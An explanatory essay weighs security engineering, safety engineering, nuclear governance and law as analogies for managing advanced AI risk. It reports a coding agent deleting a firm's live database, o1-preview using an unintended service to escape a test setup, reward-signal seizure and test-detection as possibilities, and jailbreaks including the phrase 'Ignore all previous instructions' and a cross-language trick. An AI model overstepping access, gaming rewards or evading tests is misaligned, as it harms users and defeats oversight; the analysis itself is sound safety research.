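# Which Existing Disciplines Offer the Best Analogies for Managing Advanced AI Risk

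## The question and the disciplines compared

People rely heavily on analogies with older disciplines when they think about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers who fear that an AI system might work against its owners read books on computer security and on theft by bank staff. Policy analysts study how governments oversee nuclear plants and airlines. Others point to law, which lets people with very different aims share a city without agreeing on what matters in life. These analogies lead to different conclusions, and a lesson that served one industry well can mislead in a new setting. The question is therefore which discipline gives the best guidance for each danger.

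Most of these comparisons concern advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed skilled people at a wide range of tasks and can act with little supervision. Some planners use a higher threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from the AI company Google DeepMind, covers a system that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical work. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, computers or other systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of creating files, acting on the web and delegating work to other agents.

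Alignment means making a system's goals and behaviour fit what people intend or value, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether those people are developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. These groups can want incompatible things, which is one reason law comes into the discussion.

### What agents can do at present

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks progress with the 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for software tasks that an AI completes half the time. On METR's original chart, the horizon doubled about every four months. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported fast gains that were becoming harder to measure. The gains were uneven, and models did best at work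 such as coding, where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

The time-horizon measure needs careful interpretation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated it for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that getting from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold step. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that internal figures from the developers OpenAI and Google show agents managing far shorter tasks in real research than forecasts based on METR's chart predict. By contrast,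 The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR, after an 11-week investigation of Anthropic, another developer, estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, with human researchers still in control.

Both findings can be true, because an agent can greatly speed up an expert's work and still fail when left alone with a messy problem. This makes agents awkward to compare with anything else, since they are far more skilled than a machine part but have less judgement than most employees.

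### Four kinds of risk

Shah and colleagues sort the dangers by asking who, if anyone, means harm. The answer changes the defence.

Some AI failures are accidents. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the founder, Jer Crane, in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, and some rental customers arrived to find no record of their booking. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reprints the agent's explanation that it had guessed the command would affect only a test copy. A model's after-the-fact explanation is weak evidence of what went on inside it, and the story rests largely on Crane's posts. Still, accident investigators would recognize the combination of broad access, a wrong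 guess and no confirmation step.

Misuse involves a person who intends harm, such as a hacker who uses an AI system to help attack a power grid. Bengio and colleagues report, based on AI companies' own security analyses, that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyber operations.

An AI may also act against its overseers. Shah and colleagues describe a system that gives confident wrong answers that pass its supervisors' checks, even though it has the information to tell that they are wrong. They use "knowingly" very broadly, to cover even a bias picked up in training, and the example does not require malice.

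The remaining danger comes from many AIs interacting. Suppose several shops each let an AI agent set their prices, and the agents end up keeping prices high, though no shopkeeper asked them to. Each agent serves its owner, but customers pay more. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this collusion. The paper also describes miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate. It points out that aligning every agent with its owner would not prevent conflict if the owners' interests diverge.

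Real cases can combine these risks. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Reducing one risk can also increase another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since an AI that reliably does what people want will also help people who want to do something terrible. A discipline that helps with one risk may therefore be no help with another, or make it worse.

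### Three uses of an analogy

People may look to another discipline for a prediction of how hard a problem will be, a method for working on it, or an institution to run the solution. A discipline can be good for one of these and bad for another.

Nuclear weapons are a clear example. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Nuclear history is a fairly good source of predictions about AI. Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb. Ord, one of the researchers Hatz covers, concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work until a powerful system is close, because ideas will leak, rivals will not be far behind, and little time will be left.

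The methods of nuclear nonproliferation apply less well to AI. Governments slow the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling the materials needed to make them, and several researchers propose controlling advanced computer chips similarly. But chips emit no radiation that inspectors could detect, and releasing a trained model spreads the capability in a way that has no close nuclear parallel.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, is the weakest analogy of all, though many proposals call for an AI version of it. AI software changes quickly and inspectors cannot count or weigh it, private companies lead its development, and there has been no shared shock like Hiroshima.

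Hatz still sees value in the analogy. She argues that it is useful to learn that an inspectorate will not transfer to AI, and that the radical 1940s plans for international control of atomic energy make bold proposals for AI easier to discuss. That is fair, but it sets a low standard, because a comparison that mainly shows what will not work does not provide a plan. Even the prediction about secrecy rests on a single historical case.

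### Why the choice of analogy matters

*AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, by Matthijs Maas of the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, an alien, electricity and a nuclear weapon. Each analogy makes some policies easier to think of and others easier to overlook. People who see AI as a product tend to think of product-safety rules, which can miss risks that arise during development. Seeing AI as an agent leads people to focus on incentives and the principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows things you do not, to serve your interests.

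His best example is internet policy. For over a decade, the US military treated the internet as "cyberspace", another domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. This framing expanded the military's role in cybersecurity, supported the creation of US Cyber Command, and affected how international law has since applied to operations on computer networks. Nothing about how the internet works required any of this, and someone who pictured an "information superhighway" would have thought first about commerce and public funding.

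A comparison with computer security has similarly influenced AI policy. Publishing flaws in ordinary software has tended to favour defenders, who can then fix them. People have cited that experience when arguing over whether to publish AI models that criminals might misuse. But if a new model makes fraud more convincing, the weakness lies in the habits of the people it fools, which a software patch can't fix.

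In a 2011 experiment cited in the Institute for Law & AI review, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order measures, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health-style measures. The metaphor shifted some opinions, but majorities in both groups still favoured law and order. The historical cases probably call for the same caution about how much metaphors matter, since the United States might well have set up a Cyber Command whatever the internet was called.

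### Tests of fit

Maas's practical advice is to ask which features a comparison brings forward and which it hides. For the disciplines that bear on AI risk, five questions do most of that work:

- Is there an adversary?
- Do people understand the parts of the system?
- Can people survive the failures and learn from them?
- Are the agents roughly equal in power?
- Can anyone enforce the rules?

An adversary is an intelligent opponent who looks for weaknesses in a defence and adapts to it. Metal fatigue doesn't adapt, so an engineer can estimate from past failures how often a part will break. A night watchman can't rely on past burglaries in the same way, because a burglar will go where he isn't. Shah and colleagues choose which disciplines to draw on by whether there is an adversary. Where there is none, they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well on AI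 mistakes as on human ones. For misalignment, they turn to computer security and treat the AI as an untrusted insider.

The question about parts comes from Redwood Research's *Fields that I reference when thinking about AI takeover prevention*, by a researcher who designs safeguards against misaligned AI. Failures in computer security and safety engineering tend to arise when components that people understand individually interact unexpectedly. An AI deployment has far fewer components, but people understand each of them far less. Engineers who have learned to manage complexity may therefore find little use for that skill.

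Learning from failure has made aviation and nuclear power safer, largely through systems for reporting and investigating incidents. This works only if people survive the failures and can investigate them. Shah and colleagues focus on harm on the scale of humanity as a whole, where waiting for the first example would be too dangerous. However, their approach relies heavily on the assumption that AI capabilities will grow without sudden jumps relative to the effort and computing power that go in, so that developers can test their defences as they go.

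Of the disciplines compared, law depends most on rough equality between the parties. Bargains and courts work best when no party can overpower the others, and that condition might not hold with an AI that is far more capable than its supervisors. The Redwood researcher looked for help in the history of wars and coups, where one group often suppresses or overthrows another when their power is very unequal. He came away with some broad views about when control is feasible but hardly any specific techniques.

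Enforcement requires someone to detect a breach and penalize it. A bank clerk who steals can lose the job and go to prison. It is much less obvious what penalty would be comparable for software that its owner can copy at will.

These questions also help evaluate a 2021 proposal about the burden of proof. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, and two co-authors urged the US standards agency to presume that AI risks are extensions of risks from other technology, unless someone proves otherwise. His examples in Stanford HAI's *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021) are crashes of automated vehicles and bias in credit scoring, and the presumption looks sensible for those. It looks much weaker for a system that might itself be the adversary, a possibility neither example raises.

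### The candidate fields

Security engineering is the practice of building systems that withstand deliberate attack. Security engineers develop a security mindset, the habit of asking how someone could make a design fail. The branch closest to advanced AI deals with insider threats, meaning harm by people with legitimate access. Redwood Research rates this branch the best single match for the problem of containing an untrusted AI and a rich source of designs. However, it finds no systematic method there for judging whether a set of defences is good enough.

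Safety engineering aims to prevent accidents in aircraft, chemical plants and similar systems. Its practitioners argue methodically that a system is acceptably safe, often in a document called a safety case, and this is an area where the study of insider threats is weak. Regulators such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration developed around hazardous industries, and Hatz finds the researchers who study them fairly optimistic about adapting their approach to AI. Most safety engineering, however, assumes that nothing inside the system is trying to defeat the safeguards.

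A legal order consists of publicly known rules, a recognised way to decide disputes about them, and enforcement that most people expect and support. It lets people who disagree about values coordinate, and the economist Robin Hanson has argued that common laws matter more than common values for living alongside advanced AI. Lawyers and economists also have long experience with contracts that cannot cover every case, and anyone who writes instructions for an AI agent will face the same problem.

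### Law for developers and law for agents

"Law" covers two proposals in this debate. In one, law binds the people and companies that build AI. The European Union's AI Act does this, and it borrows its approach to risk management from product-safety law. Analogies also affect how existing law applies to AI. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's developer may get some of that protection if courts liken the chatbot to a search engine, but may be liable for its output if they treat that output as new content.

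Under the other proposal, the AI agent itself obeys the law. A developer might build a law-following AI, an agent that refuses to take illegal actions. Legal alignment is the wider project of using the content, methods or institutions of law to shape how AI systems behave. Some writers would also make AI systems legal persons. They can favor this for practical reasons, such as settling who is liable, without claiming that an AI has moral standing.

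The PocketOS deletion shows how much the two proposals differ. Crane contacted lawyers afterwards, and they can ask what the companies behind the coding tool, the model and the cloud service owe his firm. A law-following agent would not have deleted the data, because it would have recognised that they belonged to someone and that nobody had given permission to destroy them. A developer could meet every statutory duty and still release an agent that lacks this restraint. Enforcement also differs, because a fine can deter a company, which has money to lose, but an agent may have no property and no interest in keeping any.

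## Security engineering as a model for AI risk

Security engineers assume that somebody will try to break in, possibly somebody no court can reach, and they try to build systems in which the attempt fails. Because this approach doesn't rely on penalties to deter attackers, it appeals to people who worry about AI agents that can't be fined. So far they have mostly borrowed a way of thinking, and AI experts disagree about whether it fits.

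### Ordinary paranoia and the security mindset

The term "security mindset" comes from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who explains it with examples that have little to do with computers. He once opened an ant farm with a friend and found a card for ordering the ants by mail. His friend was surprised that ants came by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address he wrote on the card. When he heard about SmartWater, a traceable liquid that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership, he thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and calling the police.

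*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a 2017 dialogue by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, splits this skill in two. The easier half, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking each one. The harder half is distrusting your own reasoning. Someone who does this wants a short argument that the system is safe, with as few assumptions as possible.

His main example is a website that has to check passwords. An ordinary paranoid programmer worries that a thief will read the password file, so he hides it in a protected part of the disk. Then he encrypts the file and hides the key somewhere else. He could keep encrypting keys until he had seven of them in seven places. But a thief who can read two hidden files has probably found a way to read the whole disk, and each new piece of hiding code may contain the bug that lets him in. The site can also recover the passwords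 itself, so a thief might trick it into doing that.

The better solution is not to store passwords. The site instead keeps a one-way hash, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from a password and impractical to reverse. When a user types a password, the site hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file gets nothing that the site would accept as a password, so the designer no longer has to assume that the file is unreadable, though he should still protect it as a second line of defence.

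Yudkowsky suggests writing the safety argument down as plain facts, without words like "secure" or "too hard". For example, "nobody can guess the password" becomes "every password has at least 50 bits of entropy" (about 10^15 equally likely possibilities) and "no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses". If both are true, the attacker's chance of success is below one in a thousand. The limit on guesses also needs support. If the site accepts one guess per second on each connection, and an attacker has 300,000 connections and gives up after 30 days, he gets about 780 billion guesses, which is under the limit.

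Such an argument can easily fail. A former security consultant commenting on the dialogue pointed out that a thief who has copied the file of hashes can guess on his own computers, where the site can't slow him down. The consultant considered any password below 45 bits lost in that case, and thought that anyone below 80 bits should feel uncomfortable. Yudkowsky's 50 bits are therefore adequate only while nobody steals the file, and hashing was supposed to make that assumption unnecessary. This weakens the example but supports the habit of writing assumptions down, because the gap is easy to see once the limit on guesses is stated.

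Yudkowsky is less persuasive when he suggests that many people will never acquire the deeper skill. Another commenter, who had just taken a class in computer security, noted that the exam scores formed a single hump, whereas an all-or-nothing talent should have produced two. The class used ordinary headings such as "least privilege" and "default deny" to teach much of what the dialogue presents as rare insight. If the skill can be taught, AI companies can train their staff in it instead of having to search for people with an innate talent.

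### Why a strong optimiser resembles an attacker

The link to AI starts with the dialogue's calculation about a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. There are 2^8000 possible inputs, or roughly 10^2400. If 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, a random input will do so with probability 10^-2300. At a billion random inputs per second, the expected wait for a bad one is about 10^2291 seconds, while the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. However, someone who understands the program may be able to work out a bad input directly.

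Hostility plays no part in this calculation. What makes the difference is that something is selecting inputs for their effect. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an encyclopaedia entry that sets out Yudkowsky's argument, applies the point to AI. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. An optimiser searches through many possible actions and picks the one that scores highest on some criterion.
2. Whoever chose the criterion had certain good solutions in mind. By relying on it, that person is implicitly claiming that nothing else scores higher.
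3. The claim covers every possible action, including strange ones that nobody thought to check, so it is easy to get wrong.
4. A weak search rarely reaches the strange cases. A strong search reaches them whenever they score well, and so puts the same strain on the design as an attacker would.

Arbital's central example is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfectly general agent that acts to maximise a reward signal. Hutter imagined that AIXI's creators would control the signal and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing control of the signal from them. This would not be a malfunction, because maximising reward is the design's only aim.

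Another example comes from the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed that an AI rewarded for getting better at compressing its sensory data would be drawn to science and art. The AI could earn far more reward than it would from either by setting up a machine that encrypts an endless run of zeros and later reveals the key. The data would look random until the key appeared, and then the AI could compress a huge amount of it to almost nothing, earning an enormous reward without learning anything about the world.

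Arbital puts the contrast with ordinary engineering in logical terms. A bridge builder needs one design that stands up, or ∃d Stands(d). A security engineer needs a design that resists every attack within the opponent's reach, or ∃d ∀a Resists(d, a), and surviving every attack so far doesn't prove that a design does this. The contrast is slightly overstated, because bridges have to stand up in every wind, but wind doesn't search for weak points as an attacker does.

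The argument is sound for AIXI, but AIXI is a formula that no computer could run, and the compression scheme was only a proposal. Both have an explicit quantity to maximise. Developers make current models by training, and it is not obvious that a trained model pursues its reward in the same way. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) that rewards change how a system thinks during training without becoming its goal. If he is right, the strain on the design of a trained model is weaker than the AIXI example suggests.

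*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 test in which OpenAI's model o1-preview had to hack into a practice system and retrieve a secret text. When the practice system failed to start, the model scanned the network, found the service that ran the practice systems and used it to start the target. The testers had not meant that service to be part of the exercise. The model had a goal and enough skill to find this opening, and it needed no hostility towards the testers to use it.

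### What an adversary does to a 1% failure rate

If a defence fails 1% of the time, an attacker with 100 independent tries has about a 63% chance (1 - 0.99^100) of getting through at least once.

A defence that fails 1% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent trials, whether those trials are accidents or attacks. But an attacker who finds a weakness can use it again and share it with others, while accidents don't target a known weakness. Over 10,000 uses, accidents would cause about 100 failures. An attacker needs about 100 tries on average to find a way in, and if nobody closes it, nearly all of the remaining 9,900 attempts can succeed.

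If a defence fails once in 100 attempts, an attacker has an even chance of getting through after 69 attempts and a 95% chance after 299. To hold an attacker with 100 attempts to a 1% chance overall, the defence would have to fail only about once in 10,000 attempts.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but in real attacks they seldom are. Repeating a trick that has already failed gains nothing, and an attacker who learns from each failure will succeed more often than the formula predicts. Defenders can also respond by fixing the hole or locking the attacker out. Applying the formula to AI therefore requires knowing who is making the attempts and how many they can make before being stopped.

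### Pope's objections

Pope's March 2023 post rejects the comparison with security almost entirely. At the time, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5%, far below Yudkowsky's near-certainty, and thought habits from computer security explained part of the gap.

Pope argues that machine learning is a strange domain of its own, where intuitions from security are likely to mislead. He points out that machine learning is forgiving. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model and lose little performance. They can also train a model separately on two tasks, record how its weights changed each time, and add both sets of changes to get a model that is good at both. Larger models tend to learn faster and be more robust. Cryptosystems are not forgiving in this way. For example, security engineers add random data, called a salt, to each password before hashing it. Adding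 the salt after hashing makes it nearly useless.

These examples show that trained models can survive careless handling, but a careful attack can still defeat them. Image classifiers label ordinary pictures about as well as people do, yet an attacker with access to the model's weights can flip a label by changing pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. Williams-King and colleagues count some 9,000 papers on this problem but find no satisfactory long-term defence. Yudkowsky's kilobyte calculation predicts this pattern of handling random disturbance well but failing against chosen inputs.

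Pope's better argument is that AI training has no adversary like the attackers in security. In security, a method that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers adapt. But if a training method produces an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time, using it once doesn't make it less likely to work the next time, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, doesn't adapt to get around it. Pope thinks a 99% method would be close to a full solution, since developers could train several models and have them check one another, though this checking works only if the models don't all fail together.

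He acknowledges that users try to trick deployed models into breaking their rules, and that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. But he argues that a failure that hasn't happened yet can't interfere with the training meant to prevent it. In his view, the aim should be to avoid creating a hostile system, and he notes that Yudkowsky shares this aim but expects it to be much harder to achieve.

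A critic who replied to the post found this frustrating, because the whole point of artificial intelligence is to put something intelligent inside the system. Pope answered that the security mindset would be appropriate for a misaligned AI, because it would be "thinking back", but that the laws governing training do not do this. The critic agreed that training is neutral, but he argued that it is also a search for programs that score well, and that most of the goals and data a developer might choose would lead that search to a misaligned AI. He concluded that the developer needs to look for flaws before training starts.

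By this point the two agreed more than their tone suggests. Both would treat a misaligned AI as an adversary, and neither thought the training procedure was one. They disagreed about how often ordinary training choices produce a misaligned system, an empirical question that experience with computer security can't settle.

Even on Pope's terms, a 1% failure rate may be worse than it sounds. Among 100 independently trained systems, one would be misaligned on average. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm a single system could do before anyone stopped it. Developers also choose which models to release partly by testing them, so a flaw that the tests miss is more likely to reach the public than one they catch, even if nobody intends that result.

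Pope also asks readers to imagine a terrible parenting book, one based on the security mindset that promises proof a child will grow up with exactly the intended goals. The critic told him to look into childproofing, which is a fair point about safety in the home, but admitted that it doesn't necessarily bear on values. His better reply was that children are born equipped to pick up values from the people around them, and a designer has no reason to build an AI whose goodness depends on how nicely people treat it. The stakes also differ, since parents can accept an uncertain result partly because an adult who turns out badly has about as much power as everyone else.

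Pope based his claims about AI on ChatGPT and GPT-4 as of March 2023. Clever users could get those systems to break their rules, but the systems did not steer ordinary conversations towards breaking them. He also took GPT-4's sensible answers about manipulation as a sign that the model weakly preferred to avoid manipulation. That seems generous, since a model trained to give acceptable answers would probably give them whether or not it had that preference. Developers have since moved from chatbots to agents, and in 2026 some agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, so an AI that behaves like an attacker is less hypothetical than when Pope wrote.

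### Whether a flaw needs a demonstration

Some people who know the security industry think Yudkowsky has misdescribed it. They say professionals believe in a flaw once somebody has produced a working exploit, known as a proof of concept, and give little weight to anything less. The rule has a sensible purpose, since anyone can list fifty ways a product might fail, and if two come true, people remember those, forget the other 48, and credit the author with foresight. Defenders of the rule cite Meltdown, a processor flaw disclosed in 2018, which they say the industry took seriously because researchers had code that could read another program's passwords.

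The industry doesn't follow the rule consistently, however. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has treated crashes that showed signs of memory corruption as security flaws because it presumed that someone could exploit at least some of them with enough effort. According to Yudkowsky's dialogue, the OpenBSD project, which builds a secure operating system, regards any bug that might crash the system as a critical security hole. Cryptographers held a conference on defences against attacks by quantum computers in 2006, when the best demonstration of such an attack had split 15 into 3 and 5.

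Much of the disagreement disappears once the claim is specific. If Alice tells Bob that his program has a particular security hole, he can reasonably ask to see it. But if Bob claims that his program almost certainly has no holes, Alice can doubt him without finding one, because so many programmers have said the same and been wrong.

This approach is harder to apply to AI because the historical record is much thinner. Mozilla can presume the worst about a corrupted-memory crash because many similar crashes have turned out to be exploitable. There is no comparable record of which odd behaviours in a trained model lead to disaster. Pope adds that security researchers can usually tell whether they have broken something, while alignment researchers often can't. His example is "optimisation demons", hypothetical patterns that exploit flaws in a training process to keep themselves going. One researcher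 produced such a pattern in an artificial case with 16 dimensions. About two and a half years later, another raised the number to 1,000, still tiny by the standards of real models, and got very different results that weakly suggested the problem fades with size. People interpreted these results differently, and nobody could say that gradient descent had been "broken" the way a cipher can be.

It is therefore reasonable to ask someone who claims that a current model has a specific defect to demonstrate it. But it makes little sense to require a demonstration before taking any precautions against a failure that people might not survive. However, AI developers can't guard against every failure they can imagine, and without demonstrations, the security mindset gives them no way to decide which ones to spend money on preventing.

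### Lessons from decades of patching

The history of computer security gives more definite guidance where developers already face human attackers. Developers usually add safety late. They train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it by training it further on examples such as harmful requests paired with refusals. A jailbreak is an input that gets around the refusals. Williams-King and colleagues argued in January 2025 that developers respond to jailbreaks much as software companies have long responded to break-ins, by blocking the latest attack but leaving their systems open to similar ones.

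Their best comparison is with memory errors. In a language such as C, a program can set aside 100 slots of memory and then write to a 101st, overwriting whatever is stored there. Attackers use these errors to make the computer treat their data as instructions. After decades of defensive research, memory errors still account for about 70% of the vulnerabilities reported each year. The lasting remedies are to prove the code correct, which is very laborious, or to use a language such as Rust that is designed to prevent these errors.

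Language models also fail to separate instructions from data, because the developer's instructions and the user's text reach the model as one string. From September 2022 to July 2024, users could override the developer's instructions on OpenAI's leading models by typing "Ignore all previous instructions". OpenAI then trained models to prioritise some instructions over others, but people kept finding jailbreaks that exploited the same confusion.

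The comparison is more useful for explaining the problem than for solving it. A programmer can move to Rust because a computer can, in principle, keep instructions separate from data. No one has an equivalent for ordinary English. An AI agent that handles its owner's email has to understand what the messages say, and any sentence it understands could act as an instruction.

Attacks also take less effort than defences. Williams-King and colleagues cite a study of nine attacks and four defences that found the defences "generally ineffective". Writing a new jailbreak takes little more than patience, and another language model can generate variations automatically, whereas a new defence usually requires more training. Ordinary software has the same imbalance, because professional code contains roughly 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines and an attacker may need only one.

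Security added late tends to leave gaps. The networks that make up the internet announce which routes they can offer, and the original system had no way to check these announcements, so one network could attract traffic meant for another. Engineers have been trying to add security ever since. The gaps in language models can be quite basic. GPT-4o refused, in both English and Japanese, to explain which tools someone would need to break into a car. But when researchers asked in Japanese for an answer in English, it began listing tools. They suspect that its safety training included examples in each language but none that crossed between them.

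Analysts often run suspicious programs inside a simulated computer, so some malware looks for signs of simulation, such as an unusually small hard drive, and behaves harmlessly if it finds them. Williams-King and colleagues argue that a sufficiently devious model could do the same by checking for news sites or an internet connection. They were describing a possibility, and malware authors write these checks deliberately, whereas a model would have to learn them in training. Still, the example is a good reason to treat clean test results as limited evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

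For systems whose failure would be catastrophic, the paper recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system has certain properties. It also cites NASA, which has spent about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line program to get it down to about four bugs, or 0.01 per thousand lines. Ordinary professional code of that length would have between 6,000 and 20,000. NASA has still lost missions worth hundreds of millions of dollars to software faults. Its engineers also had the advantage of knowing what the software was supposed to do. The paper acknowledges that the theorems people would most like to prove about AI involve things such as human intentions, which are hard to put into mathematics.

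Williams-King and colleagues predicted that attackers would keep winning until developers adopted more principled designs. Their evidence came from GPT-4o, o1-preview and other models that have since been replaced, so some of the tricks they describe may no longer work. That wouldn't refute their prediction, because they expected developers to fix individual tricks while attackers found new ones. A better test would be whether finding a new jailbreak takes much more effort than it used to, and whether that effort keeps rising when attackers can use AI too.

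### Which branch of security comes closest

Security covers several fields, and some fit AI risk better than others. In Redwood Research's comparison of fields, Buck Shlegeris assumes that the AI is trying to get around its safeguards and asks which fields have experience with that problem. He ranks insider threat first overall and considers adversarial risk analysis the closest in method. He considers computer security useful in practice but a poor guide to thinking about the problem, and he expects little from physical security.

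Shlegeris has a mixed view of computer security. A misaligned AI that caused a catastrophe would probably exploit ordinary software flaws, so fixing them is directly useful. But the typical software flaw is a bad interaction between well-understood parts, which makes it a poor model for an AI's failures. For example, a website may paste a visitor's text into a database command, and the database may then run that text as a command. When a language model misbehaves after reading a string of gibberish, nobody can trace the fault through the parts in this way. Shlegeris also thinks the methods of theoretical computer security are wrong for AI, because people can prove almost nothing about these models. He therefore disagrees with the call for formal methods, at least for existing models. Williams-King and colleagues could reply that developers should build different models, but those would arrive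 too late for a company that has to supervise an AI this year.

Physical security faces real opponents and involves simpler systems. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires power plants to withstand trained attackers who are willing to die, carry explosives and may have inside help. Inspectors first work through attack scenarios on a model of the site. A mock assault team then tries to reach the safety equipment and simulate destroying enough of it to damage the reactor. The regulator has written down what kind of attacker a plant must be able to stop, though it keeps the numbers secret, and AI developers could use a similar description of what their safeguards must withstand. Shlegeris, who admits that he knows little about physical security, guesses that it has no general method to teach other fields, but he may be underrating it.

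Adversarial risk analysis uses game theory to allocate defences against an opponent who will respond to them. Los Angeles airport has used it to randomise its security, and the US government has used similar methods to assign air marshals and coast guard patrols. To see why randomising helps, suppose a guard can watch one of two gates and will stop any break-in there, and a break-in would cost $3 million at gate A and $1 million at gate B. If he always watches A, the attacker goes to B and does $1 million of damage. If he chooses A at random three-quarters of the time, the expected damage is $750,000 whichever gate the attacker picks, and no other split does better.

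Shlegeris likes this approach because it quantifies both the cost of a defence and the harm it prevents. The approach is weaker for AI because these numbers are harder to estimate. A coast guard has a good idea of how fast smugglers travel and how likely a patrol is to spot them, but developers know much less about what their AI could do or how it would act. In the example, they might not know how many gates there are. Shlegeris does not know of anyone who has used the method to argue that they have met a safety obligation.

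In the remaining field, insider threat, every restriction on staff makes theft or sabotage harder but also reduces the work they can do, and an AI developer faces the same trade-off. Insiders also have more to lose than outsiders. A hacker blocked by a website can come back under another name, but a dismissed bank clerk can't. Shlegeris thinks a scheming AI would be in the clerk's position, because its situation becomes much worse once the developer knows it is scheming. If he is right, the AI would get far fewer tries than the earlier calculation assumed. If the defence stops 99% of attempts and the attacker loses access at the first failure, the attacker's chance of success is 1% instead of 63%.

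This holds only if the company notices the failed attempt and acts on it. In some ways an AI developer is better placed to do so than an employer, since its AI can't go home, compare notes with colleagues or look things up on a private computer. But employers usually have some idea of why staff steal or sabotage, such as money or a grudge, and developers know far less about what might motivate an AI.

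The analogy is weakest where security depends on most insiders being loyal. A large technology company can be confident that 90% of its employees aren't spies. It can't be as confident about copies of an AI, because they share the same training and may all be disloyal. When a programmer submits a sensitive change, the company can ask a randomly chosen colleague to review it, and the colleague will almost certainly be honest. Shlegeris considers this precaution useless if the change and the review both come from copies of the same AI.

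## The argument for common laws over shared values

Defences against insiders work best when most insiders are loyal. Two strangers in the same city can live side by side without being loyal to each other or wanting the same things, because the law forbids robbery and they usually obey it. Some writers think people could live alongside AI on similar terms. If they are right, an AI's values matter less than whether it obeys the law.

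### Hanson's choice of country

Robin Hanson made this argument in 2009, after two conversations that disappointed him. He had asked his students what sort of robots they wanted in the future, and most wanted weak, short-lived ones with no values of their own. Then, at a workshop, about two dozen experts mostly agreed that it was very important for robots to have the right values. Hanson thought the students were wrong to want feeble robots and the experts wrong to put values first.

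He asks the reader to imagine having to move to another country. A sensible emigrant would look for a place where she already knew and liked people, her skills were in demand, goods were cheap, and she was in little danger of losing her property or her life. She wouldn't rank countries by how weak their people were, or by their answers to survey questions about values. If she were retiring, she might stop caring about demand for her skills, but she would still want protection from thieves.

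By the same reasoning, Hanson argues, a country should want immigrants who are capable and keep the law, because natives can trade with them and needn't fear them. Immigrants' tastes also matter, but Hanson expects their effects to be small compared with those of peace and productivity. A keen hiker might prefer immigrants who dislike hiking and won't crowd the trails, while someone who loves a particular cuisine might prefer immigrants who share that taste, since local shops will then stock more of it.

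Finally, he applies the argument to robots, starting with the period when they are not vastly more capable than people. He argues that the two can then be productive partners, and that they most need a law both accept as a good enough way to settle disputes. If robots get what they want mainly through voluntary trade, people have little reason to care what that is.

Once robots are vastly more capable, people will have few skills to sell and, like the retired emigrant, will need others to respect their property. Hanson hopes robots will do so if they keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves. He expects that in such a rich world even a modest income from property would buy a comfortable life. He mostly assumes, rather than shows, that much stronger machines would keep to this arrangement.

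The emigrant can ignore survey answers partly because every country on her list is full of humans, who need food and clean air as she does and mostly dislike killing. A reader who replied to Hanson asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips, a standard example of an AI with a harmless-sounding goal and no concern for anything else. Such an AI could trade peacefully with people for years without valuing their survival.

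Hanson also allows that a country might worry about immigrants who could vote to overturn its laws or who were unhappy enough to revolt. In both cases the immigrants' values matter because they could change or destroy the legal order. Robots vastly more capable than people could presumably do the same, so the argument is much stronger for the early stage than for the later one.

### Grace's argument from checking

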